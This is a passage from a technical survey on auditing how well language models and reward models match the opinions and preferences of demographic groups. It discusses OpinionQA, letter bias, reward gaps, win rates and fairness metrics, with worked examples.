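| Group 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Leaning model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Uniform model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
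| Model that always picks A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

With ordered options, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals. For the leaning model, the totals after A, B and C are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For group 1 they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.0, so group 1's score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. Group 2's totals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, each 0.1 away from the model's, so its score is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.90. The gap between the two groups' scores is 0.23.

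The uniform model gives every answer the same probability, yet it scores higher than the leaning model with both groups. It also scores 0.10 higher with group 2 than with group 1, because group 2's answers are more evenly spread. A model can therefore score high with a group without agreeing with it, and its scores can differ between groups even if it has no leaning. An auditor can guard against this by reporting the uniform model's score with every group beside the real model's. Here the leaning model scores 0.17 below the uniform model with group 1 and 0.03 below it with group 2, so some of the gap comes from its leaning.

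### The 2023 result on OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues scored nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All nine are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern still shapes how people discuss the subject. The four base models, trained only on internet text, best matched moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, the newest tuned model in the study.

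| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

The income groups switched order, but the gaps between them are small (0.024 before and 0.016 after), and the drop that all the groups share is several times larger. Every group in the table scored lower than it did with davinci, and the score for the very conservative fell about twice as much as the score for liberals.

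Scores fell across groups because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of Americans, including Democrats. Amplifying majority preferences would likely produce this pattern, but the study did not test that mechanism.

A model's score can drop because it has become too certain, without people being less satisfied with its answers. Suppose 80% of a group would answer yes to a yes/no question. A model that answers yes 80% of the time scores a perfect 1.0, while one that always answers yes scores 0.8. Yet the model that always answers yes agrees with a randomly chosen member 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the model with the perfect score. The score rewards reproducing a group's disagreements, which matters more if the model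 is supposed to reflect the range of views in a society than if each user just wants an answer they agree with.

For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with a sharpened version of each political group's answers, in which the most popular option received nearly all the weight. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. This is better evidence of a political leaning than the raw scores. On religion, however, the same model matched conservatives best, so an average over all topics can hide a reversal on one of them.

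All nine models scored poorly with people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Almost none of the contractors who supplied feedback for InstructGPT were over 65, and the groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled those contractors. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating this resemblance as proof of cause, because the data behind the production models is not public. AI21's tuned model kept the base models' pattern, scoring 0.813 with the lowest income group and 0.790 with the highest, so tuning on human feedback evidently doesn't have to move a model closer to wealthy people's opinions.

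### When the answers follow the letters

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubted that the probabilities a model assigns to survey answers express opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts about people. Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, while nearly all answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. But a given model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions.

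Much of the difference between models came from a bias toward whichever option was labeled A. All the models had this bias, including those tuned on human feedback. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible option orders, the base models' answers became almost uniform. On average, they were no closer to the US population's answers than to a uniform distribution. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but their averaged answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. Tuning tended to bring the answers closer to the census only among models with more than 70 billion parameters.

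As a result, the groups that appeared best represented were the ones whose own answers were closest to uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship on the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. The leaning model in the example above could be giving the letter A a probability of 0.4 whichever option it labels. If so, averaging its answers over the original and reversed option orders produces the uniform model, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.23 to 0.10.

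Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and different prompts, and report that their results held. But shuffling doesn't remove the advantage of groups with evenly spread answers, and that advantage could even produce the reversal between income groups. Suppose 80% of high earners and 60% of low earners answer yes to a question. A model split evenly between yes and no scores 0.7 with the high earners and 0.9 with the low earners. A model that always says yes scores 0.8 and 0.6. The better-matched group changes from low earners to high earners, although both groups favour yes and the models differ only in how certain they are. It isn't clear how much of the 2023 shift arose this way, but the comparison with sharpened answers makes it unlikely that all of the political shift did.

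In an experiment on OpinionQA, Jo (2026, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*) changed only the temperature of a small model, Llama-3.2 1B. Temperature makes a model's probabilities flatter or sharper without changing the order of its answers. One well-chosen temperature for all questions reduced the mean distance from the human answers from 0.22 to 0.17, and a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. So for this model, adjusting certainty alone removed about half of the measured mismatch. Jo needed the human answers to choose the temperatures, so this method can't improve a model on questions nobody has polled. But the result does show that an auditor comparing two models should check whether the ranking of groups stays the same when the temperature changes.

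### Scoring the reward model instead

A reward model never refuses a question or wanders off the topic, and in RLHF it is the component that carries the raters' pooled preferences into the language model. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the score to seven open reward models, using 493 OpinionQA questions and the PRISM conversations. For each survey question $q$, Yang paired the question with every possible answer $c$, recorded the reward $r(q,c)$, and turned the rewards into probabilities:

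$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Yang then compared these with each group's answers, using the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA and the Jensen–Shannon distance for PRISM.

The level of the scores depended mainly on the reward model. For all PRISM participants together, scores ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. The order of the groups was more stable. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of reward models was 0.67, where 1 means two models put the groups in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, which is weaker support for a stable order. PRISM's participants also mostly judged different conversations, so a group's score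 there depends in part on what its members chose to talk about.

Yang concludes that reward models consistently favour the same groups. On OpinionQA, the best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well. This resembles the pattern for base models in 2023 and is nearly the opposite of the pattern for OpenAI's tuned models. We would also expect it if the reward models' answers were close to uniform. The probabilities calculated from the rewards depend on the rewards' scale. A difference of 0.1 between two options gives probabilities of about 52% and 48%, while a difference of 5 gives about 99% and 1%. Reward models with narrow ranges would all rank the groups by how evenly spread each group's answers are, and would agree with one another for that reason alone. Comparing each group's score with the score that uniform answers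 would get for that group would help separate this explanation from a shared bias.

Yang also argues that only the ranking matters, since two reward models that rank responses in the same order would produce the same tuned model. That isn't generally true under the KL penalty, where the size of a reward difference determines how far the tuned model moves. Even if it were true, a stable order of groups is not the same as a stable order of responses.

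If a model could adopt a group's views on request, a poor default match would matter less. Yang tested this by describing the group in the prompt through a short biography, an instruction to answer like a member of the group, or an answer to an earlier survey question. In most cases, the reward models matched the group better without any description. The effects were statistically significant but small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard measure of effect size).

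The same three methods had worked somewhat better on language models. Santurkar and colleagues tried them for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, and most models' answers moved closer to those of the group named in the prompt. But the models tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

### Models from 2025

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, instead asked models to write a percentage for each option, after showing them five examples of the format. They used the Wasserstein score to compare eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey.

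GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Liu and colleagues also score the average human distribution against each country as a baseline. A country with unusual opinions will be far from any shared model, and the baseline shows how far it is from people in general. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the baseline did, and it matched some other wealthy countries better. It matched most countries worse than the baseline did, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. Chile was also closer to the human average than to the model, despite its high raw score.

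Asking in the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 cases across models, countries and prompting methods. For example, DeepSeek-R1's score with China was 0.817 in English and 0.850 in Chinese. However, GPT-5's score with Germany was slightly lower in German (0.880) than in English (0.883). The earlier GlobalOpinionQA study found that translation did not help with an older model, Claude, but it used token probabilities and tested only three languages. An auditor who tests a model only in English may overstate how badly it matches people who would use it in another language.

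A model that writes "31%" may be using its knowledge of surveys to estimate how people in general would answer, and its own replies to users could still lean heavily one way. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of getting survey answers from models and found that the method changes the measured alignment. Letting a model reason before it answered did not consistently improve the match. Scores from written percentages and scores from token probabilities therefore belong in separate tables, and the difference between GPT-5's 0.86 and text-davinci-003's 0.7 on another survey can't be taken as progress.

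Neither method measures what a model writes when a user asks for advice. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the leanings they measured would appear in conversation, though they mention studies that found similar leanings in other settings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers may not consistently match what it writes freely. Before making a claim about users, an auditor can rephrase a sample of the same questions as ordinary requests, have people label the position each reply takes, and check whether the groups rank in the same order.

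### Opinions that go together

The formula treats each question separately. Suppose half of a group supports only a tax cut and the other half supports only a new welfare programme. A model could simulate a group in which half the people support both policies and half support neither. It would score 1.0 on each question, even though none of its simulated people would hold a combination of views that exists in the real group.

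Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether a model that scores better on single questions also gets the right combinations of answers. They tried two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer like each of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was a prompt describing the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that one member of the team had earlier helped to fine-tune on Reddit posts from each group. Every version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

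OpinionGPT's answers were closer to the human answers than plain Phi-3's for all ten groups, and answers from the descriptive prompt were closer for nine. The prompt often reduced a group to a single stereotyped answer, while OpinionGPT tended to exaggerate how much members of a group disagreed.

To examine combinations, the researchers took each group's average answer to every question and calculated, for each pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then correlated this pattern with the one in the human data. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999, and randomly shuffled data gave about 0. The descriptive prompt reached 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090, although OpinionGPT had scored better on single questions. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the prompt rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell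 to −0.018.

Each of these correlations is based on the averages of ten overlapping groups, so they show how views vary between groups, not which views individuals hold together. The experiment also used only one small model. For an audit, a low score is still a warning once letter bias and certainty are ruled out, because a model whose answers to single questions are far from a group's must also get the group's combinations of answers wrong. But a high score doesn't show that the model represents the group's outlook.

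### Comparing models before and after tuning

Scores for finished models don't show when a mismatch arose. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared four chat models with their base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For three of the four, they could also test an intermediate version that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not yet tuned on preferences.

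The researchers used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in all seven countries had answered. They scored agreement as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of answers and each country's. The base Llama 2 model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, whereas Llama 2 Chat agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Both models agreed more with Americans than with Jordanians or the Chinese, but the gap was larger in the chat model, at 4.5 points rather than 0.3 for Jordanians and 3.1 rather than 1.4 for the Chinese. The other chat models showed similar trends, while agreement with Germans and Australians barely changed relative to Americans.

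Ryan and colleagues also measured how well the models worked for different speakers, which is closer to what users would notice. In one test, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The base models were right roughly 5% to 8% of the time, with little difference between American, Indian and Nigerian English. Fine-tuning Mistral on example answers raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the largest difference between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Indian English speakers fell behind American English speakers, even though the fine-tuned model was much more accurate for them than the base model.

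Tuning did not always favour American users in this way. On a reading test in nine languages, scores rose significantly in most languages and fell significantly in none. The developers of one chat model, Tülu 2, meant to train it in English, but about 13% of its example answers were in other languages, which probably explains much of its improvement. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got worse in six of the nine languages on a second test that required finding answers in a passage.

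These results are hard to attribute to pooled human preferences. In the dialect test, most of the change came from training on example answers, before any preference tuning. GPT-4, not human raters, then supplied the preferences used to tune three of the four chat models. Only Llama 2 Chat used human feedback, and Meta had not released the version from before that feedback, so nobody outside the company could separate the effect of the feedback from that of the examples. Ryan and colleagues say they cannot test the effect of individual changes to the procedure.

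They also found that a language model doesn't necessarily end up with the opinions of the reward model used to tune it. The Starling reward model ranked countries much as American adults did in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). But the language model trained on its rewards kept roughly the same ranking as its Mistral base model, probably because questions about countries rarely came up during tuning. Yang's scores are therefore weaker evidence of how a finished model will behave.

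To isolate the effect of aggregation, researchers would need at least two models that share a starting point, prompts and training method and differ only in how the developers combined the groups' preferences. Comparing a base model with a chat model supports only the narrower claim that tuning as a whole moved the model away from a group's answers.

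## Scoring each group's preferences: win rates, accuracy and reward gaps

An auditor has to judge whether a group likes a model's responses from the choices the group's members make between responses. Researchers turn these choices into win rates, reward accuracies, preference margins and reward gaps. Which group a model appears to serve worse can depend on the score used, partly because preference margins and reward gaps have no natural scale.

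### How each score works

A per-group win rate is the share of comparisons in which a group's members prefer one model's response to another's. An auditor gives both models the same prompts and shows group members the two responses in random order, without naming the models. A tie usually counts as half a win. If women make 200 comparisons, and a tuned model gets 104 wins and 20 ties, its win rate with women is 114/200, or 57%. This is the most direct of the scores, because people judge responses the models produced. But it only compares two models, so a high win rate over a bad model doesn't show that the group is satisfied. It also requires new judgements for every new model.

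The other scores can use choices that a dataset already contains. Suppose that, for a request $x$, a rater chose response $y_w$ over response $y_l$. A reward model ranks this pair correctly if it gives $y_w$ the higher reward. Its reward accuracy for a group is the share of the group's pairs that it ranks correctly, and guessing would give 50%. An auditor can score a model tuned with DPO in the same way, using its implied reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$.

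A preference margin measures how strongly the tuned model favours the chosen response:

$$m = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Margins have no upper or lower limit, so a few pairs can dominate a group's average. If a group's five margins are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9, the model favours the chosen response in 80% of pairs, but the mean margin is −1. Margins also depend on response length, because a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens and longer responses usually have lower totals. A group that likes long answers may therefore have low margins before any tuning. Subtracting the starting model's margin on the same pair removes most of this effect and leaves the change due to tuning.

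A reward gap is the difference between two groups' average rewards. This simple calculation can easily mislead when the rewards come from two separately trained models, because their scores have no common zero point.

### Testing on people the model hasn't seen

An auditor who trains a reward model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest should put each rater entirely on one side of the split. In PRISM, a single opening turn can produce six pairs. If a rater's pairs fall on both sides, the model can score well by learning that rater's taste, and the result will overstate how well it serves other members of the group. Averaging within each rater before averaging across the group also helps, because it keeps raters who made many comparisons from dominating the result.

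*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) splits PRISM by rater, using 85% of each country's participants for training and 15% for testing. This leaves few people in the test set, about four for a country with 27 participants. An auditor who only wants to score a finished reward model can avoid this problem by testing it on every participant, provided its developers didn't train it on the same data.

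The researchers tested two open reward models, Tülu 3 and the much smaller OpenAssistant, on seven countries. They also used several methods to tune both models for each country. The table compares the shared Tülu 3 model with the most accurate country-tuned version of each model in their main results.

| Country | Shared Tülu 3 | Best country version of Tülu 3 | Best country version of OpenAssistant |
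|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 63.6% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| South Africa | 63.4% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| New Zealand | 61.6% | 65.7% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 66.2% | 66.6% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| Israel | 62.7% | 65.5% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 68.8% | 69.6% | 66.1% |

The shared model was least accurate for Mexico, where it did little better than guessing. With only the Tülu 3 versions, however, New Zealand would have the largest shortfall, about 4 points to Mexico's 2. Adding the OpenAssistant versions raises Mexico's shortfall to 16 points. One of them predicted two-thirds of the Mexican participants' choices, so those choices weren't simply random. These shortfalls are probably too large, because each is based on whichever of several models scored best on the same few test participants. Oh and colleagues left out the US and the UK, which they regard as representing majority opinion,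 so the results can't show how far other countries fall behind those two.

Accuracy for a group can be low even when no better model exists, because the group's members disagree with one another. If 70% of a group prefers one response in every pair and 30% prefers the other, no shared model can get more than 70% of the group's choices right. The more the members disagree, the lower this maximum is. A version of the model tuned for the group gives a rough estimate of the maximum, but the estimate will be too low if that version is trained on too few comparisons.

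### What an average can hide

Suppose a reward model ranks 900 comparisons from one group with 70% accuracy and 100 from another with 55%. It gets 630 + 55 = 685 of the 1,000 right, which is a micro average of 68.5%. The macro average, which weights the two groups equally, is 62.5%. The gap in accuracy between the groups is 15 points. The table compares this model with two alternatives.

| Reward model | Group with 900 comparisons | Group with 100 comparisons | Micro average | Macro average | Gap |
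|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 55% | 68.5% | 62.5% | 15 points |
| Second | 73% | 40% | 69.7% | 56.5% | 33 points |
| Third | 56% | 54% | 55.8% | 55.0% | 2 points |

A developer who looked only at the micro average would choose the second model, which gets most of the smaller group's choices wrong. One who looked only at the gap would choose the third, which is worse than the first for both groups. The first model has the best macro average.

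The macro average, however, depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. If the larger group consists of three subgroups, each with 70% accuracy, counting them separately raises the first model's macro average to 66.25%, although the model has not changed. The macro average also gives a group with ten comparisons as much weight as one with 900. It is therefore best to fix the groups in advance and report every group's score, with its number of raters and comparisons, alongside both averages.

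### Margins by level of education

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in real data. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B with ordinary DPO on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. They sampled 425 test examples from each dataset and plotted the mean preference margin for each level of education alongside the micro and macro averages. On both datasets, some groups were well above the micro average and others far below it. Less-represented groups tended to fall below both averages.

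This fits the idea that a model learns less about people who supply less of the feedback, but the evidence is weak. Neither the text nor the figure's caption gives confidence intervals for the margins. A group that made up 3% of the test examples would have only about 13 pairs, so one or two extreme margins could change its position. The plot also covers only the tuned model, and some groups' margins may already have been low before tuning, for example because their members preferred longer responses or asked about different things.

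Imai and colleagues propose a method, also called MixDPO, that doesn't need group labels. Ordinary DPO uses one value of $\beta$ for every comparison, whereas MixDPO learns a distribution over $\beta$ during training to account for differences in how strongly people hold their preferences. They tried log-normal and gamma distributions. When they tuned Pythia-2.8B, another small model, mean margins on PRISM were at least as high as with DPO for every demographic group they examined, and both averages rose.

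However, higher margins don't necessarily mean the model predicts a group's choices better. In DPO, the predicted probability of a choice depends on $\beta$ times the change in the margin since the start of tuning. To predict that people will choose a response 70% of the time, the margin has to change by about 8.5 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 17 if it is 0.05. A method that learns a different $\beta$ can therefore change everyone's margins without changing any predicted preference. Reward accuracy doesn't have this problem, so accuracies for each education group would be better evidence that MixDPO helps the groups with less data.

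### Why average rewards can't be compared directly

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the training loss. The number can differ from prompt to prompt. If an auditor trains one reward model on men's choices and another on women's, and a chatbot's responses get an average reward of 3 from the men's model and −1 from the women's, the gap of 4 is meaningless. Adding 10 to every reward from the women's model would reverse the gap without changing that model's predicted choices.

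The units of reward also differ between groups. Suppose 90% of people in each of two groups prefer the same response, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2. If 30% of the second group's answers are random clicks, only 78% of its recorded choices will favour that response, and its reward difference will shrink to about 1.3. The second group will then appear to have a weaker preference, when the only difference is that its raters answered less carefully.

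Using one reward model for everyone doesn't solve the problem. If two groups send the same prompts and get the same responses, a reward model with no information about the user gives both groups identical rewards. Any gap must come from differences in the groups' prompts, and the training loss doesn't make rewards comparable between prompts.

This affects the benchmark in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Song and colleagues reasonably argue that people from different groups ask different questions, so a test that requires identical prompts may miss some unfairness. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight academic disciplines, such as physics and economics, on the preprint server arXiv. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper's title, and the response was the real abstract. They assume that these abstracts are equally good because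 experts wrote them, and call a reward model unfair if its average reward differs between disciplines. All eight reward models they tested showed statistically significant differences, with at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differing in each model.

To compare the reward models, the researchers divided the largest difference between disciplines by the model's overall mean reward. This gave 12% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on a general leaderboard, and 263% for a version of Tülu 2.5. Another model scored −112% because its mean reward is negative. The measure depends on where zero falls on a model's reward scale. If a model's averages for the disciplines run from 10 to 11, with an overall mean of 10.5, it scores about 10%. Subtracting 10 from every reward raises the score to 200%, though the model still ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order.

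Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the top two on the leaderboard had the lowest percentages. Their F-statistic supports this less clearly. It compares the differences between disciplines with the variation within them, and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. By this measure, one of the top two had the smallest differences of all eight models, but the other, Nemotron, had the second largest.

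It is also unclear whether such differences would harm anyone. When developers tune a language model, adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the exact solution. So if a reward model gives every response about economics a low score, the tuned model can still learn to write the best of them.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

One way to compare groups is to measure how far the shared model takes each group from the starting model towards the best model available for that group. Let $R_g(\pi)$ be the average reward that group $g$'s reward model gives to the responses of model $\pi$, and let $\pi_g^*$ be a model tuned for that group alone. The normalised score is

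$$n_g(\pi) = \frac{R_g(\pi) - R_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{R_g(\pi_g^*) - R_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

A score of 0 means the group is no better off than with the starting model, and 1 means it does as well as with its own model. If all the models answer the same prompts, the arbitrary constants cancel in the subtractions. Any difference in units cancels in the division.

Suppose the first group's average reward is 2.0 with the starting model, 3.5 with the shared model and 4.0 with its own model. Its score is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. The second group's averages are −5.0, −4.6 and −4.2, so its score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.50. Tuning gave the first group three-quarters of the possible improvement and the second group half, which can't be seen from the 8.1-unit gap between their raw averages with the shared model.

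The score's denominator depends on how good the group's own model is, and that model may be poor if the group supplied few comparisons. If the second group's own model reached only −4.5, the group's score would rise to 0.80, and it would look better served than the first group even though the shared model had not changed. When a group's own model barely improves on the starting model, the score can become huge or change sign. A group can also look worse served than it is, because a model tuned hard against a reward model may learn to exploit its mistakes and get rewards that real people wouldn't agree with. Scoring all the models with a second reward model, trained on different members of the group, reduces this risk.

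The score also doesn't show how strongly each group holds its preferences. A group with mild preferences and a group with strong ones get the same score when each receives its full improvement. The unnormalised rewards should appear beside the score, and any claim that two groups are equally satisfied needs evidence from people.

### Language models as stand-ins for a group

Researchers often ask a language model to choose the better response instead of paying people to compare every new pair of models. Imai and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare their models' responses before and after preference tuning. On PRISM, Pythia-2.8B's win rate was 51.1% with DPO and 62.3% with the gamma version of MixDPO. An appendix table lists 58.7% and 64.0% for what appear to be the same settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that a language model's biases may have affected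 these results.

They also cite evidence that this type of judge agrees closely with human judgements overall. But that evidence doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo can judge as any particular group would, and these win rates don't distinguish between groups. To get per-group win rates, an auditor would have to tell the judge whose preferences to apply, for instance by describing "a retired woman in rural Chile". Such descriptions rarely helped reward models match a group's survey answers, so an auditor shouldn't assume they work here.

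Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, show how poorly a language-model judge can predict people's preferences when they differ from its own. From 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people, they created an artificial population that always disagreed with the majority. A judge with ordinary instructions agreed with this population on only 27% of test comparisons. The researchers then had a language model write principles that might explain 65 of the population's choices. Given these principles, a GPT-4o judge agreed with 66% of the choices in a separate test set. In a larger test, with 324 comparisons for writing the principles and 324 for testing them, agreement was 34% with ordinary instructions and 61% with the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

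This test is extreme because no real group reverses everyone else's choices, and both judges are now old. The procedure is still a good model for validating a stand-in. The auditor collects choices from members of the group, holds some back, and measures how often the judge reproduces the held-back choices. To be useful, the judge should agree with the group more often than it does when given no information about the group. How often two members of the group agree with each other shows how much agreement is reasonable to expect from the judge.

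Overall agreement can still be misleading. If a group makes the same choice as everyone else in 80% of comparisons, a judge that ignores the group can reach 80% agreement with it. The group could lose in the other 20%, so the auditor has to check those comparisons separately. Oh and colleagues built a similar test set from the pairs that a country's participants and the shared reward model ranked in opposite order. They warn that some of these disagreements may be rater errors, so a very high score on them isn't necessarily good.

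A judge's errors also distort the win rate. Suppose a judge reproduces a group's choice with probability $a$, whichever model wrote the preferred response. If the group's true win rate is $w$, the judge will report

$$w' = aw + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If the true win rate is 70%, a judge with 80% accuracy gives a measured win rate of 62%, and a judge with 65% accuracy gives 56%. Two groups that prefer the tuned model equally often will therefore appear 6 points apart if the judge is 80% accurate for one and 65% accurate for the other. An auditor can correct for this by estimating the judge's accuracy $a$ separately for each group. The correction fails if the judge systematically favours one model, for example because it scores longer responses higher, so the auditor should also compare the judge's win rates with some human win rates for the same pair of models.

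### Fairness definitions for reward models

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, adapt three definitions of fairness from research on classification. They start from the probability that the reward model gives to the response a person chose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is $p = \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model ranks the pair correctly if $p$ is above 0.5. Their training method adds a penalty when the reward model doesn't meet a chosen definition.

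Demographic parity requires the average of $p$ to be the same for every group. In most research on classification, the term means that groups receive favourable decisions, such as loans, at equal rates, whether or not their members qualify. Here the favourable outcome is a correct prediction of the group's choices, so the measure resembles a gap in reward accuracy but also depends on the model's confidence.

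Equalised odds requires the average $p$ to be the same for each group on the pairs that the model ranks correctly, and also on the pairs that it ranks wrongly. The usual definition divides cases by the true answer, but Choi and colleagues divide them by whether the model was right, so a model can meet their definition while being much less accurate for one group. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for one group and 55% accurate for another, and that for both groups $p$ averages 0.8 when the model is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. This meets their definition exactly, but the demographic parity measure is 0.65 for the first group and 0.575 for the second.

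Their version of counterfactual fairness compares groups only among people who share another attribute that may legitimately matter. For example, an educational chatbot may reasonably treat children and adults differently, so the definition would compare girls with boys and women with men. This is narrower than asking how the model would have treated the same person if they had belonged to another group, which is what the name suggests.

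A reward model that gave every response the same reward would set $p$ to 0.5 everywhere and show no gap under demographic parity or counterfactual fairness. These measures are therefore meaningful only when reported with each group's accuracy. Choi and colleagues train their models for accuracy as well as fairness. They also prove an upper bound on the remaining gaps, which loosens as the smallest group shrinks.

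They trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, but the main tests didn't measure whether PRISM's groups were better served. One test used BBQ, a set of questions that shows whether a model relies on stereotypes about the people a question mentions. With the demographic parity penalty, the bias score for Google's Gemma-2-2B on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8. This is useful evidence of how the model treats people it reads about, but a model can avoid stereotypes about older people and still give answers that older users dislike.

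Choi and colleagues also give a theorem that a fairer reward model leads to a tuned model that is at least as fair, apart from a small error term. An auditor should still test the tuned model directly, because tuning doesn't always transfer the reward model's opinions to the language model, as Ryan and colleagues found with Starling.

### Who belongs to the group

These studies use "group" to mean different things. An accuracy gap between older and younger raters is evidence about how well a model serves people of different ages, unlike a gap between prompts about older and younger people or between texts by economists and physicists.

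| Study | What defines a group | Where the choices come from |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | The rater's education and other attributes | Human raters |
| Oh and colleagues | The rater's country | Human raters |
| Choi and colleagues, training | The rater's demographic attributes | Human raters |
| Choi and colleagues, BBQ test | The people a question mentions | No choices, since the questions have correct answers |
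| Song and colleagues | The discipline of a paper's author | No choices, only reward scores |
| Zhao and colleagues | How common a simulated user's preferences are | Formulas and assigned styles |

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) deliberately defines its groups without demographics. In one experiment, the researchers simulated 100 users by giving each a random set of weights on the scores of ten reward models. A user's support rate is the average share of other users who would rank that user's pairs in the same order. The 15% of users with the lowest support rates formed the minority. In the other experiment, 500 simulated users each preferred one writing style. Of these users, 85% preferred either a business or an academic style, and 5% preferred each of three other styles.

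In the experiment with writing styles, an ordinary reward model got 71.7% of all choices right. Its accuracy was 78.8% for the majority but only 31.5% for the minority, whose choices it usually ranked in the wrong order. The macro average of the two is about 55%. In the other experiment, accuracy was 83.2% overall, 87.9% for the majority and 56.7% for the minority. Pooling can therefore serve people with rare preferences very badly, at least when an experiment makes those preferences as distinct as these.

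Zhao and colleagues' method, PAFO, trains a specialised reward model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate each group's specialist on that group's comparisons. It raised accuracy on writing styles to 74.5% for the minority, compared with 78.7% for the majority. Most of that gain came from giving the reward model information about who the user was and what they had liked before. An existing method for personalising reward models had already reached 69.7% for the minority.

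The researchers also measured how unequal accuracy was between individual users, which doesn't require sorting them into groups. One measure, the coefficient of variation, divides the standard deviation of the users' accuracies by their mean. It is informative only with many comparisons per user. If a model were exactly 78% accurate for everyone, testing it on 20 comparisons per user would produce a value of about 0.12 by chance. PAFO's value on writing styles was 0.13, so most of the remaining inequality may be noise.

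Another measure, the slope of accuracy against support rate, could help explain a demographic gap. On Community Alignment's shared prompts, an auditor could calculate an approximate support rate for real raters. Suppose a reward model is less accurate for older raters than for younger ones. If the gap disappears when the auditor compares older and younger raters with similar support rates, it probably exists because more older raters have unusual preferences. If the gap remains, the auditor should look for a cause specific to older raters, such as the topics they asked about or how consistently they chose.

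## Counting whose safety judgements a pooled label overrides

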